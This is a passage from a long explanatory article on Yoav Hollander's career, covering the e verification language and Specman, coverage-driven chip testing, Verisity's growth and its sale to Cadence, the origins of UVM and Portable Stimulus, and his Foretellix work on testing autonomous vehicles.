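# The career of Yoav Hollander: the e language, Verisity and Foretellix

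## What problem did Hollander set out to solve, and how do e and Specman work?

Yoav Hollander is an Israeli engineer who created e, a programming language for finding faults in chip designs, and Specman, the software that runs it. He co-founded Verisity to sell them, and later founded Foretellix, which makes software for testing automated vehicles. The Org's *Yoav Hollander* lists him as Foretellix's chief technology officer. His field is verification, the search for faults in an engineered system before anyone uses it. In *Welcome to the Foretellix blog. Here is a short introduction*, Hollander (2015) described the job as finding bugs "before they annoy a customer / destroy a project / kill somebody".

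### Testing a chip that does not exist yet

Unlike software, a chip mostly cannot be corrected after release, because manufacture fixes the circuit in silicon. A fault found later usually means changing the design and paying for another production run. Engineers therefore test the design before manufacture. They write it as text in a hardware description language, commonly Verilog or VHDL, and run that text in a simulator, a program that calculates what the circuit would do from one clock tick to the next. The simulated circuit is called the device under test. Kirshenbaum (2003), in *Understanding the "e" verification language*, put this testing at 40 to 70% of a project's resources. It remains difficult. Siemens' *FutureCast 2026* cites a 2024 industry study in which only 14% of chip projects produced a working chip on the first production run, the lowest figure in more than twenty years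 of tracking.

Around 1990, engineers relied mainly on directed tests, in which someone writes the inputs by hand for one chosen situation. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, a team listed the chip's features in a document or spreadsheet, wrote tests for them and ticked each one off when it passed in simulation. Efrat Shneydor of Cadence's Specman team writes in *Why Do We Need a Verification Language?* (2016) that the test for a processor might be a long file of instructions, which a program in C, Pascal or a scripting language fed one by one into the design. Shneydor adds that designs were small enough for most engineers to be happy with this approach.

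Hollander described his complaints about existing ways of testing circuit designs in his patent *Method and apparatus for test generation during circuit design*, filed in 1998. Directed tests fit one design and were hard to reuse on the next. Many teams computed all the inputs before a simulation and examined the outputs after it, so they discovered a fault in the middle of a long run only at the end. By then the internal state that might have explained the fault was gone, and someone had to run the simulation again to the point where the fault occurred. The code for such a test environment was often twice as long as the design itself.

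Some engineers already wrote programs that generated large numbers of random packets within set limits, but these programs finished before the simulation started, so they could not react to it. The patent's example is a circuit that moves blocks of data to and from memory and should abandon a transfer if a new value arrives in its count register. A tester would like to write that value in the last clock cycle of the transfer, but nobody knows beforehand when that cycle will come. A test program running alongside the simulator can wait for that cycle. Such programs also existed, but each could take several months to develop and generally suited a single architecture.

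Random testing and testing that responds to the simulation both existed before Hollander's work, but engineers had to build them afresh for every chip. He set out to reduce that labour. The industry had usually tried to speed up verification with faster simulators, but engineers still had to write the tests and work out what they had missed.

### From consulting to a language

Hollander has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Ben-Gurion University. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Yoav Hollander*, he was technical leader at the Israeli design centre of the American chip maker National Semiconductor, where he developed a general verification environment for CPUs. From 1990 he consulted for semiconductor companies. Verisity's *Notice of 2002 Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2002) lists National Semiconductor among his clients, so he may have developed the CPU environment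 before or during his consulting years.

Another client was Digital Equipment Corporation, then a major computer maker. Its Israeli design centre needed an environment that could test a chip both in simulation before manufacture and on the finished silicon. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Hollander was instrumental in building it, and the centre used it on virtually all of its designs. Verisity's filing states only that he worked on it.

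Hollander developed e in Israel in 1992, with help from Amos Noy, Yaron Kashai and Guy Mosenson. The name comes from "English minus minus", a play on C++. According to a blog post from Siemens, whose chip-design software competes with Cadence's, Specman began as a tool for National Semiconductor and a few other clients. That fits with what Hollander was doing for a living at the time. Verisity, founded in 1995, began selling Specman to the public in 1996.

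### The parts of e and Specman

e is a hardware verification language, meaning a language for writing chip tests, as distinct from one for describing the chip. Specman loads or compiles files of e code and runs them next to the simulator, passing data back and forth as the simulation proceeds.

Everything else in Specman depends on its link to the simulated design. Specman can set ("drive") or read ("sample") any signal inside the design, by default once per clock edge. In early versions, the engineer referred to a signal by writing its name between tick marks. Simulators differed in how outside programs could connect to them, and Specman hid the differences behind one interface, so the same e code could work with several simulators. Hollander already had uses beyond chips in mind. In his patent, he listed other systems the method could test, including air traffic control, medical equipment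 and software with no hardware, and noted that the main thing to adapt for each was the interface.

The engineer next describes the data the device takes in. The basic unit is the struct, a bundle of named fields and the operations that belong to them. A packet, for instance, has a kind, a size and an address. Constraints are rules that define which field values are legal and how fields depend on one another. The engineer states them as facts about the data, without writing a procedure for satisfying them. A struct can also acquire a more specific type during a test. When a packet starts to arrive, its kind may be unknown, so the program treats it as a generic packet and reclassifies it, for example as a control packet, once the relevant bits have arrived.

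Specman produces tests from these descriptions by constrained-random generation, which fills the fields with random values that obey every rule. A constraint solver, called Pgen in the early versions, finds these values. Pgen worked through a struct field by field, typically in the order in which the engineer had declared the fields. The order can matter a good deal, because different orders can produce legal tests that cover some cases better than others. For example, packets might be 1 to 500 bytes long, with a rule that control packets must be shorter than 128 bytes. If the solver picks the kind first, half the packets are control packets. If it picks the size first, only about a quarter of the packets are short enough to be control packets, and half of those are, so control packets fall to roughly one in eight.

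Purely random inputs are a poor way to find faults. Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016), a post on Hollander's blog, uses the example of an arithmetic unit with two 32-bit operands and four operations. Its inputs come to 66 bits, which makes far too many combinations to try. If a tester can do a million runs with evenly distributed random operands, the chance that either operand is ever zero is about 1 in 2,000, yet designers are especially likely to make mistakes in handling zero. Hollander advises splitting the values into groups that might behave differently, such as zero, the largest integer and small negative numbers, and giving each group a share of the runs. A tester who knows the design can add more groups. For example, if the unit multiplies numbers below 64 by looking up the answer and uses a slower circuit for the rest, then 63, 64 and 65 are worth testing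 individually.

Generated inputs are useful only if a checker, the code that decides whether the device behaved correctly, examines the output. In e, a checker can compare data with a reference model or check the order and timing of events. An event is any occurrence the engineer chooses to name, such as a request on a bus. A rule might then require a grant to follow each request within five clock cycles. Because these checks run during the simulation, Specman can report a violation when it happens, while the engineer can still inspect the state of the design.

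Functional coverage is the record of which situations on a planned list have occurred in testing. *System and method for measuring temporal coverage detection*, a patent by Hollander, Plotnikov and Kashai filed in 1999, describes how Specman collects it. The engineer ties a group of items to an event, and each time the event occurs the software records the value of every item. It sorts the values into ranges, or buckets, and any bucket that stays empty is a hole. Coverage can also include transitions from one state to another. The most useful refinement is probably cross coverage, which counts combinations. Hollander's first patent explains it with coloured shapes. The tests may have included every colour and every shape but never a red ball, and separate lists of colours and shapes would not show that gap.

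These lists differ from code coverage, the older measure of which lines of the design have run. Hollander thought code coverage was useful but a weak sign of quality, because it can reach 100% "even if someone forgot to implement half the functionality".

The feature that people most associate with e is "extend". It lets an engineer add fields, constraints or checks to a struct, or change what its operations do, from a different file without editing the original code. The changes apply to every instance of that struct in the program. In ordinary object-oriented languages, the engineer had to either edit the original, which risked breaking working code, or derive a new type from it, which meant also duplicating the types that interact with it. With "extend", a team can describe a processor core once and add a separate file for each chip that contains the core. A test can be a very short file,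 often just a few extra constraints on top of the shared environment.

Computer scientists call this style aspect-oriented programming, because it gathers into one place a concern that would otherwise be scattered over many parts of a program. In *The e Language*, Hollander, Morley and Noy (2001) described e in those terms to an academic conference in Zurich. The chip industry already used e widely, so they could present it as a "living, industrial scale" example of aspect-oriented programming.

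### Closing the loop, with an example

Together, the parts make up coverage-driven verification, or CDV. The engineer states the rules and lists the situations the tests should reach. Specman generates random tests, runs them, checks the results and adds up the coverage. Now and then the engineer reads the coverage report and adds constraints that steer new tests toward the situations not yet reached.

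In an example much simpler than real code, a router chip accepts two kinds of packet, each 1 to 500 bytes long, and each test sends one packet.

```
type packet_kind : [DATA, CONTROL];

struct packet {
    kind : packet_kind;
    size : uint;
    keep size in [1..500];

    event sent;
    cover sent is {
        item kind;
        item size using ranges = {
            range([1]); range([2..499]); range([500]);
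        };
        cross kind, size;
    };
};
```

The "keep" line is the constraint. The "cover" block asks Specman to record the kind and size of each packet when it is sent, and to cross the two. After 1,000 tests the coverage table might look like this:

| Kind | 1 byte | 2–499 bytes | 500 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 | 497 | 1 |
| Control | 1 | 499 | 0 |

Both kinds of packet and all three size ranges have occurred, but there is a hole because no test has sent a control packet of the maximum size. Half the packets are control packets and one in 500 has the maximum size, so a random test hits that cell with probability 1 in 1,000. If each test has probability *p* of hitting a cell and the tests are independent, then *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 tests that is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The engineer would need about 4,600 tests to be 99% sure of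 a hit.

Or the engineer can add a constraint in a separate file:

```
extend packet {
    keep soft size == select {
        20 : 500;
        80 : [1..499];
    };
};
```

"Soft" marks a preference that other constraints may override, and the numbers are weights. One packet in five now has the maximum size, so one in ten is a control packet of that size. The chance that 44 tests all miss the cell is 0.9^44, just under 1%. A few lines of text remove the need for several thousand simulations, each of which may take a long time in a real project.

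Hollander thinks tests should hit each coverage cell several times while varying everything else, because a fault may appear only under some further condition.

The example also makes the method look better than it is, because packet size is an input that the engineer can specify. Many cells depend on conditions deep inside the design. Suppose an internal buffer is either full or not full, and a nearby control circuit is in one of five states. That makes ten combinations, none of which the engineer can set directly. Speeding up the incoming traffic may or may not fill the buffer, and whatever fills it could make some of the states unlikely.

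Hollander hoped early on to automate this step. The 1998 patent sketches a command that would read the coverage results and write a new e file aimed at the holes, though only the simple ones that concern input fields. In Foretellix's *Dynamic verification in one picture* (2017), he described filling holes in chip testing as slow work for "very experienced and expensive people" and said that many attempts to automate it had met with no great success. The loop automated the writing of individual tests, but deciding where to aim them still took skill.

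### What a full table leaves out

If every cell in the router's table is full, we know only that each listed situation has occurred. The router might fail only when two control packets arrive back to back, but the table has no cell for that case and so cannot show that the tests missed it. Hollander wrote that coverage should be "a reflection of our fears". This is good advice, but it means that a team records only what it thought to worry about, a limit he openly acknowledged. Coverage lists grow during a project because a newly found bug often reveals a situation that nobody had listed. Adding that situation lowers the coverage score until tests reach it.

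Missing checkers are as hard to see. The router might cut the last byte off every 500-byte control packet. If the only checker confirms that each packet that goes in also comes out, the tests will fill that cell of the table and the fault will occur every time, but the report will show full coverage with no errors. Coverage measures what the tests have exercised, and a fault is found only if a checker detects it. Mark Hampton of the tool vendor Certess made a related point in EE Times. Hampton (2008) wrote that CDV had spread widely, but that the industry also widely accepted that it measured verification incompletely. For example, a line of code can count as covered merely as a side effect of a test meant for something else. Hampton had a commercial interest in saying so, but the point holds, and Hollander concedes most of it in his own posts, where he writes that no realistic system is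 ever free of bugs and that testing by simulation carries no absolute guarantee.

### Did testers need a language of their own?

By Shneydor's account, when Specman appeared, competitors told customers, "We manage quite well writing our verification environments with other languages." Shneydor answers that directed tests did not scale as designs grew. An engineer with a constraint-based environment adds one constraint where a colleague with directed tests may have to change hundreds of files, some ten years old and so obscure that nobody dares to modify them. Shneydor takes the industry's 2005 adoption of SystemVerilog, a standard language with its own verification features, as proof that the critics were wrong.

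Shneydor was writing for the company that sells Specman, on the twentieth anniversary of its launch, and does not name the critics. But there is some outside support in the Siemens post, which says that Sun Microsystems developed a verification tool called Vera and that it too later went on sale. Hollander was therefore not alone in finding the ordinary languages inadequate. The post also says that companies could not easily share or buy test models because there were several incompatible languages.

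The patent *System and method for automated design verification*, by Michael McNamara and others, made a different early criticism, this time of the tools themselves, calling Specman, Vera and two other products "difficult to use, sell, and integrate". This was a rival's view, as McNamara had co-founded another verification company, SureFire. He joined Verisity when it bought SureFire in 1999.

The argument about scale is good, but it supports constraints and coverage more than it supports e. Hollander's 1998 patent describes the invention as "readily adapted for use with any programming language". Patent applicants claim as much as they can, so this is weak evidence, but it is plausible. A determined team could have written a constraint solver and a coverage recorder as a C++ library. "Extend" would have been harder to imitate, because it changes what a type means throughout a program, and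 C++ has no way to reopen a finished type from another file.

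## How did Verisity grow, and why did Cadence buy it?

In about nine and a half years as an independent company, Verisity turned a consultant's tool into a business with $58 million in annual revenue. Cadence, a much larger supplier of chip-design software, bought it in April 2005 for about $315 million.

### Two founding years, two names

Verisity was formed in September 1995 and started work in January 1996, according to its *Form 10-K* (2005), the annual report it filed with the American stock-market regulator. *Verisity*, an InternetNews profile from shortly before the company went public, gives 1996 as the founding year, apparently counting from the start of operations.

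Verisity was first called InSpec Validation Systems. Under that name, it showed Specman at the 1996 Design Automation Conference, the industry's main trade event. It changed its name to Verisity in March 1997, according to *Verisity sold at $280m value*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

Sources also differ on Hollander's part in the founding. Globes and Cadence both call him the founder, but Verisity called him "our co-founder" in its 2002 proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will be voting on. The proxy statement is probably the better guide, since it is the company's own formal account of its directors. Globes and Cadence may call him the founder because he created e and was the only one of Verisity's directors and executive officers in 2002 who had been there from the start.

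Hollander was chief technology officer and a director throughout, but other people ran the business. Moshe Gavrielov became chief executive in March 1998, after more than nine years at the chip maker LSI Logic, where he held several senior posts. Ziv Binyamini, who would work with Hollander again at Foretellix, joined from Intel as principal researcher in November 1997 and took over research and development in October 1998. At Intel he had co-managed a group in Haifa that dealt with software for verifying logic designs.

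The board included two venture capitalists. Tali Aben of the Israeli firm Gemini joined in December 1996. Pierre Lamond of Sequoia Capital, an American firm, joined in August 1997 and became chairman in April 2001. Lamond also chaired Vitesse Semiconductor, a customer that accounted for about $2 million, or 5%, of Verisity's 2001 revenue.

### Licences, SureFire and the stock market

Verisity mostly licensed its software for a fixed period, usually a year. Customers often paid upfront, but the company recorded the money as revenue gradually over the term. In Globes' *Verisity against the current* (2001), Gavrielov said this conservative approach "helps us sleep at night". By then Verisity had more than 200 customers, and repeat customers accounted for 98% of its revenue in the latest quarter. Gavrielov expected most growth over the next two years to come from selling more licences to the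 same companies. This made revenue fairly predictable, but also tied Verisity closely to its customers' research budgets.

In November 1999 Verisity bought Michael McNamara's company, SureFire Verification, and with it a code-coverage tool called SureCov. SureCov also tracks which internal states the design has entered and how it moves between them, and it can identify redundant tests. Specman already recorded functional coverage, but only for situations that engineers had listed. Code coverage needs no such list, so it can reveal parts of the design that they forgot to test. McNamara became Verisity's senior vice president of technology and joined its board, and SureFire's head of sales, Lawrence Lapides, took the same job at Verisity.

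Verisity listed its shares on Nasdaq on 20 March 2001 at $7 each. Globes printed the year as 2000, but WilmerHale's *IPO Market Completes Slow 2001 with Modest Upturn* (2002), a law firm's review of new listings, gives the 2001 date and the same price. Verisity's accounts are also consistent with 2001, because its cash rose from $18.4 million at the end of 2000 to $58.5 million a year later.

Verisity went public in a weak market, after the technology bubble had burst. Globes described it as the first Israeli company to list on Nasdaq since then. Verisity had hoped for $8 to $10 a share but sold at $7, which raised $26.8 million and valued the whole business at about $130 million. The shares initially rose, ending 2001 at $18.95, up 171%, which made Verisity the best-performing new listing of the year in WilmerHale's table.

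The annual accounts cover the company's last years as a private business and its whole time on the stock market.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Net profit or loss ($m) | Research and development ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 21.5 | −4.4 | 7.3 |
| 2001 | 38.7 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| 2002 | 52.5 | 13.4 | 9.2 |
| 2003 | 48.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| 2004 | 58.0 | −9.5 | 16.2 |

Verisity's revenue grew by 80% in 2001 and 36% in 2002, even though the electronics industry was in a long slump. The slump reached Verisity in 2003. Customers put off spending or cancelled projects, and many of the smaller ones went out of business. This reduced the share of revenue from start-ups and firms that license out ready-made circuit designs, which was 24% in the third quarter of 2001 and, according to Globes, 8% by the time of the sale.

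Verisity's position among its competitors held up better. Its main rival was Synopsys, another large supplier of chip-design software, and Gavrielov thought in 2001 that Verisity had more than half of its market. Reports put its share at 55% for 2002, and Verisity quoted 67% for 2003, from the research firm Gartner Dataquest. The trend is probably real, but Verisity chose which figures to quote, and the segment was narrow enough that a company with two thirds of it had revenue of only $48.5 million.

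### Axis and the need for speed

Verisity tried to widen that market by buying Axis Systems for about $80 million, in a deal that closed on 9 February 2004. It seems to have paid partly in shares, since its cash fell by only $36.5 million that year and shareholders' equity rose by $41 million despite the loss.

Until then Verisity had no simulator of its own. It had to keep its test generator, Specman, working with simulators from Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, although Synopsys and Mentor were also direct competitors. Axis's simulator, Xsim, could handle designs written in a mixture of languages. Verisity could now offer Specman and Xsim as one package, called SpeXsim.

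Axis also made accelerators, machines that simulate a design on special hardware because ordinary computers are too slow. Its Xtreme system could simulate up to a million clock cycles per second, on designs of up to 100 million logic gates. Speed helps any method that relies on many random tests, especially when testing a whole chip, because each test takes longer and may involve the software that will run on the chip. Another Axis product, XoC, tested hardware and software together on designs built around ARM processors.

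The two companies already knew each other's technology, as Axis had been one of several toolmakers licensed to use e. Verisity had also developed a way to translate parts of an e test program into a form that accelerators could run. Without this translation, an accelerator may spend much of its time waiting for the test program, which runs on an ordinary computer beside it.

Verisity was also selling a new product of its own, vManager. Large projects ran tests on many computers at once, with teams in several places. vManager turned the written test plan into something a computer could track, and showed managers which parts of the plan the tests had covered and where they were failing. With Specman, SureCov, vManager and the Axis machines, Verisity could offer tools for most of the verification process. It called the collection "verification process automation".

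This was a sensible plan, but it was expensive. The staff grew from 205 to 295 during 2004, while the new products brought in little revenue. The older business was also having trouble. In April, Verisity (2004) announced first-quarter revenue of about $10.2 million without Axis, less than it had expected and down from just over $12 million in each of the previous three quarters. Its shares, which had reached $13.98 earlier in the year, had fallen as low as $4.56 by the third quarter.

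### The terms of the sale

Cadence (2005) announced on 12 January that it had agreed to buy Verisity for $12 a share in cash. Globes reported a 62% premium over the market price, which implies that the shares had been trading at about $7.40, barely above their listing price almost four years earlier.

Verisity's directors and senior managers signed agreements on the same day to vote for the sale and against any rival bid, even one the board considered better. The agreements covered 10.5% of the company's shares, according to Cadence's *Schedule 13D*, a filing on large shareholdings. Hollander held 1,316,163 of those shares, more than half, and nearly five times as many as Gavrielov. At $12 each, they were worth $15.8 million. Globes reported his proceeds as $16.3 million, which may include share options.

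Verisity (2005) announced on 30 March that its shareholders had approved the sale, and Cadence (2005) reported on 7 April that it had completed the purchase for about $315 million. Globes had reported a price of $280 million in January, and the filings account for nearly all of the difference.

| Share count | Shares (millions) | Value at $12 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Globes, January 2005 | 23.5 | 282 |
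| End of 2004, worked out from the Schedule 13D | 24.0 | 289 |
| 28 February 2005, from Verisity's annual report | 24.5 | 294 |
| At completion, worked out from the cash paid | 25.4 | 305 |

Globes multiplied $12 by a share count that was already slightly low, and the number of shares then kept rising. This was most likely because employees used their options to buy shares before the sale closed, since $12 was well above the share price for most of the previous year. In its 2005 accounts, Cadence recorded a cash payment of $304.6 million. It also took over employee options worth $10.6 million, for a total of $315.2 million. The accounts give a higher total of $325.4 million because they also include $6.9 million in acquisition costs and $3.3 million for ending contracts.

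None of these figures is net of Verisity's cash, which was $54.5 million at the end of 2004, so the net cost to Cadence was probably nearer $260 million.

### Cadence's reasons, and the doubts

Mike Fister, Cadence's chief executive, praised Verisity's "highly innovative team and successful business" and said that electronics companies needed help with increasingly complex systems. Gavrielov said that customers wanted to automate all of verification, from the first plan to the decision that testing was finished, and that this required combining Verisity's tools and the simulators in a single system.

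Cadence already had much of the rest of that system. Its *Form 10-K* (2005) describes Incisive, a family of verification products built around one simulator, and Palladium, Cadence's own hardware for speeding up simulation. Incisive included some test generation, but Specman was the leading product of its kind. After the purchase, Cadence announced plans to join Specman to the Incisive simulator and to use vManager across the Incisive family. It also planned to connect Axis's Xtreme machines, although these overlapped with Palladium. Cadence therefore seems to have bought Verisity mainly for Specman and vManager, and less for the Axis hardware, which Verisity had acquired only a year earlier.

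Cadence wrote in its accounts that it bought Verisity "to acquire key personnel and technology", but it gave the same reason for several other companies it bought in 2003 and 2004. The price is more informative. Verisity cost almost four times the $87.6 million that Cadence initially paid for Verplex, the most expensive of those companies. Cadence assigned only $34 million of the price to Verisity's existing technology and order backlog, and $221.7 million to goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset. Accounting rules do not let a company list its new employees as an asset, so goodwill includes whatever Cadence paid for Hollander and his colleagues, and for future sales it hoped to make.

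Globes reported that unnamed market sources thought the price looked impressive but said that Verisity's shares had never performed especially well and that the company was not very profitable. The shares had fallen about 40% since the start of 2004. Globes calculated that Cadence was paying four times Verisity's expected 2005 sales, a normal multiple for the industry. With Cadence's figure of $315 million, the multiple would be about 4.5.

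The sceptics were right about the shares' recent performance, since even at $12, anyone who had bought at the end of 2001 was losing more than a third. But they overlooked 2001 itself, when no other new listing did better, and they were too harsh about profits. Verisity's net profit was 25% of revenue in 2002 and 18% in 2003.

The accounting for Axis also contributed heavily to the 2004 loss. Verisity's operating loss that year was $15.9 million, of which $13.1 million came from non-cash charges, up from $0.2 million in 2003. Accounting rules also prevented Verisity from ever reporting $15.3 million of revenue from contracts that Axis had signed before the purchase, because Axis had already done most of the work. About $11.5 million of that revenue would otherwise have appeared within a year. Without these two effects, Verisity would, by a rough estimate, have made an operating profit of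 several million dollars. Verisity's orders in the last quarter of 2004 were the highest in its history.

Verisity's weakness was the cost of selling. It spent 38% of its revenue on sales and marketing in 2002 and 51% in 2004, as it tried to sell a growing range of products against much bigger competitors. Cadence had about twenty times Verisity's revenue and already had salespeople calling on chip designers around the world, so it could reasonably expect to spend less on selling Specman.

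## What became of Hollander and of e after the sale?

When Cadence announced the purchase in January 2005, it promised Hollander an "integral role" in setting the direction of its verification technology. On the day the sale closed, Cadence named him chief technology officer of its new Verification Division, headed by Gavrielov. The Org lists the same title for him.

No source gives the date Hollander left Cadence. Gavrielov had left by 2008, when he became chief executive of the chip maker Xilinx. Hollander seems to have stayed longer, because in October 2011 Cadence filed a patent application that listed him as the first inventor. By July 2015 he was writing as Foretellix and had been studying the testing of large systems "for a while now", so he probably left some time before that.

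### What he worked on at Cadence

Trea's list of Hollander's patents, *Yoav Z. Hollander*, includes four that belong to Cadence or its Israeli subsidiary. One of these, on creating tests automatically, seems to date from Verisity, since an application with nearly the same title appeared three weeks before the sale closed. Two others concern debugging. The first automates part of the search for a fault's cause. The second, *Transaction correlation system*, by Kinderman, Givaty and colleagues, records a few details of each test run that are likely to matter in debugging and shows the runs in tables. Random testing increases the need for such tools, because a night of simulations can produce many failures that someone has to explain.

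The 2011 application, Cadence's *Systems and methods for automatically generating executable system level-tests*, became the most influential of the four. It deals with the system on chip, a single chip that holds processors, memory and many other components. Testing one often means writing a program that runs on the chip's own processors, and whoever writes it has to know how all the components connect. With Hollander's method, the engineer states only what the test should achieve.

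The patent's example is a chip that can take video from a network, a camera or its own memory and show it on a built-in screen or an external one. An engineer asks for a video at 30 frames per second. A rule in the chip's description limits network video to 24 frames per second, so the software works out that this video must come from the camera or from memory. If the engineer asks for two videos at once, the software sends the second to the external screen, because another rule limits the built-in screen to input from one video controller at a time.

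To do this, the software works backwards from the request. The chip's description lists the conditions each action needs and the conditions it produces. Decoding a video needs video data, so the software adds an action that supplies the data, then adds whatever that action needs. It combines the rules for all these actions into one problem, which it can write in e, and translates the problem into a formula of true-or-false variables. A solver then either finds an order of actions and values for their settings that satisfy every rule, or reports that none exists. The software turns the solution into a C program. It can also collect many solutions and choose among them at random, so that one short request produces many different tests.

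Specman's solver filled in the fields of a packet that the engineer had described. Here the solver also decides what happens and in what order.

### e and SystemVerilog

By then the IEEE, an engineers' association that issues technical standards, had published e as IEEE 1647. The latest edition dates from June 2019. But SystemVerilog, which the industry standardised in the year of the sale, added constraints, random generation and functional coverage to the design language Verilog.

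Shneydor, of Cadence's Specman team, recalls that people who objected to e then came to agree that testers needed a special language, but thought it should resemble Verilog. Shneydor answers that resembling Verilog was not enough, because users of SystemVerilog had to build libraries on top of it to configure test environments, send sequences of inputs and report messages.

This is a weak argument for e, because Verisity had done much the same thing for its own language. In 2002 it released the e Reuse Methodology (eRM), with libraries for sequences and messages. SystemVerilog also had advantages beyond its features, since designers and testers could share one language and a team that knew Verilog had less to learn. For a specialist, e may well have been the better tool, mainly because of "extend", but a company choosing for hundreds of engineers had good reasons to prefer the more familiar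 language.

Verisity's methodology, eRM, was more successful than its language. eRM was a set of conventions for writing test code that other teams could reuse. It covered how to name files, divide a test environment into parts and package code. After the sale, Cadence adapted it for SystemVerilog as the Universal Reuse Methodology (URM). URM and AVM, a library from Mentor Graphics, then contributed to the Open Verification Methodology (OVM). OVM led to the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), which the standards body Accellera publishes and chip testers now use widely.

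Foretellix's claim in *Our team* that UVM "followed" Hollander's methodology therefore has some justification, although Mentor also contributed. Engineers who have never read e now organise their tests in ways that Verisity set out for it. UVM lacks e's "extend", however, because SystemVerilog cannot reopen a finished class from another file. UVM users instead derive a new class and have the library substitute it for the old one.

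Cadence has kept developing Specman. About ten years after the launch, a much more advanced solver called IntelliGen replaced Pgen, and engineers can now connect to a design's signals through declared ports instead of tick marks. e also has a library for UVM, a methodology that began in e. Engineers still use the language, but it is no longer the obvious choice for a new team that it was when Verisity had two thirds of its market.

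### Portable Stimulus

UVM works well for single blocks of a chip. It is less useful for whole chips, and its tests do not move easily between platforms, as Accellera (2020) explained in a tutorial. A team may want to run the same test in a simulator, on an accelerator and on the finished silicon. Brownell and Khundakjie (2017) pointed out in *Creating Portable Stimulus Models with the Upcoming Accellera Standard* that engineers were rewriting it in a different language for each. Digital's Israeli design centre had brought Hollander a version of this problem in the early 1990s.

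Accellera's remedy is the Portable Test and Stimulus Standard, usually called Portable Stimulus. An engineer describes a test once, in terms of actions, the data that passes between them and the resources they compete for. A tool then generates code for each platform.

Mentor pressed for the portable stimulus standard in 2014, and Accellera set up a working group in January 2015, according to Siemens' *Mentor Announces Joint Portable Stimulus Contribution with Cadence, Breker*. The group drew up more than 100 requirements. In September 2015, Anderson (2015) announced in *Breker, Cadence, and Mentor Accelerate Portable Stimulus Standard* that the three rival toolmakers were jointly contributing technology. The group later voted almost unanimously to base the standard on a language from Mentor and Cadence. Accellera approved version 1.0 in June 2018 (Accellera, 2018) and version 2.0 in April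 2021 (Accellera, 2021).

The Org credits Hollander with having "authored or co-authored" the Portable Stimulus Standard. He is linked to the standard by his 2011 patent, which uses System-Level Notation (SLN). Cadence built its product Perspec around SLN and, according to an interview on SemiWiki, introduced the product that same year. A Cadence employee writing as tomacadence (2017) states in *A Seamless Path to the Portable Stimulus Standard* that the standard's actions, inputs, outputs, locks and constraints "all come directly" from SLN.

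That post was advertising Perspec, and Siemens' *Portable Stimulus Takes an Important Step Forward* gives Mentor's graph-based tool equal credit. Still, the resemblance to the patent is plain. Accellera's *Portable Test and Stimulus Standard* (2018) lists Hollander's co-inventor Matan Vax among the active participants, as one of Cadence's representatives, but does not list Hollander. On this evidence, Hollander helped to invent the ideas behind the standard, and others wrote it. The standard also lets engineers extend an existing action, much as "extend" does in e.

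### From chips to larger systems

In July 2015 Hollander started a blog to ask whether CDV could be extended from chips to "complex socio-technical systems", in which people and institutions matter as well as machines. He had no product to promote, and wrote of Foretellix's plans that "even we are not quite sure what we are doing". His posts from the first month include an account of a breakfast conversation with two friends about simulating the effects of transport policy.

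The blog grew out of a symposium on testing autonomous vehicles that Hollander had attended in Stuttgart a few weeks earlier. He had sent his notes to several people, and their thoughtful replies encouraged him to write in public. In the notes, published as Foretellix's *My impressions from the Stuttgart Autonomous Vehicles Test & Development symposium* (2015), he called himself "a complete outsider" and wrote that the industry tested in almost the opposite way from chip makers. Most tests put a human driver in a car or a driving simulator. A few ran automatically on the car's electronic hardware, and hardly any used software alone.

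He also heard arguments he remembered from the early days of CDV. One lecturer said that the possible combinations of conditions outnumbered the atoms in the universe, so nobody could test them all. Hollander replied that nobody can test every sum of two integers either, but engineers know how to test an adder. Others made sure their random tests matched the real distribution of traffic. He objected that such tests would never find rare problems, such as railway tracks that reflect a car's radar.

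Hollander asked people why they did not use CDV. Suppliers did not want to hand detailed models of their products to competitors. Many managers had trained when cars were mainly mechanical. Regulators did not ask for simulated tests, perhaps because they did not know such tests were possible. He thought the biggest reason might be that few people had seen a complete CDV system at work. Another reason was that a physical test gives a result anyone can understand, while the value of thousands of simplified simulations is hard to explain to a manager.

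The industry changed, as Hollander had expected. By January 2017 he could cite an interview in which the chief executive of Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, said the company learned more from about a billion simulated miles a year than from driving on streets. Hollander was more cautious in his summary of the second Stuttgart symposium, writing that verification had improved but still had "a long way to go".

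### One framework for everything?

In November 2015 Hollander proposed something much broader. Foretellix's *Is a Universal Verification Framework possible?* (2015) asks whether a single set of tools could test chips, robots, aircraft, power stations, computer security and city traffic. He called the idea "slightly crazy" and gave the case against it first. These fields test differently for good reasons. Security testers mainly feed a system bad input and watch for crashes, while most others check that it does the right thing with good input. Traffic planners look almost entirely for poor performance. A framework that suited everyone might offer little more than a programming language. Many fields also had their own simulators, and people who knew those would probably prefer to add testing features to them.

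His main reason for hope was the history of chip testing. Ethernet controllers, arithmetic units and memory caches had once seemed like "different kingdoms", but engineers now tested all of them with CDV. He also argued that large systems cross the boundaries between fields. An autonomous car contains chips, machine learning and software that attackers may target, and if each part has its own incompatible test system, the car as a whole is hard to judge.

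Hollander thought lawsuits might create demand for better testing. Even if autonomous cars cut fatal accidents in the United States from about 100 a day to 20, he reasoned, lawyers could still argue several times a day that poor testing had killed someone, and regulators would eventually set strict rules.

The comparison with chips is less encouraging than Hollander made it sound. Chip blocks all ran in similar simulators and usually had fairly complete specifications. He acknowledged in the same post that autonomous systems face an "infinite world" and are hard to specify, which makes both the coverage list and the checkers harder to write. He concluded that the universal framework was probably impossible for now and suggested trying a single field first.

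He hoped to build a smaller version sooner, the System Verification Framework. In a guide to the blog's posts, Foretellix said the framework would run scenarios on many platforms and allow for checks that should hold most of the time.

### What the sensors see

Specman could set any signal in a simulated chip, but a self-driving car senses the road through cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It is easy to invent a scene in which a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, but very hard to calculate the synchronized readings that all the sensors would produce. In Foretellix's *The “Synthetic Sensor Input” problem in AV verification* (2017), Hollander wrote that he wished this problem would go away.

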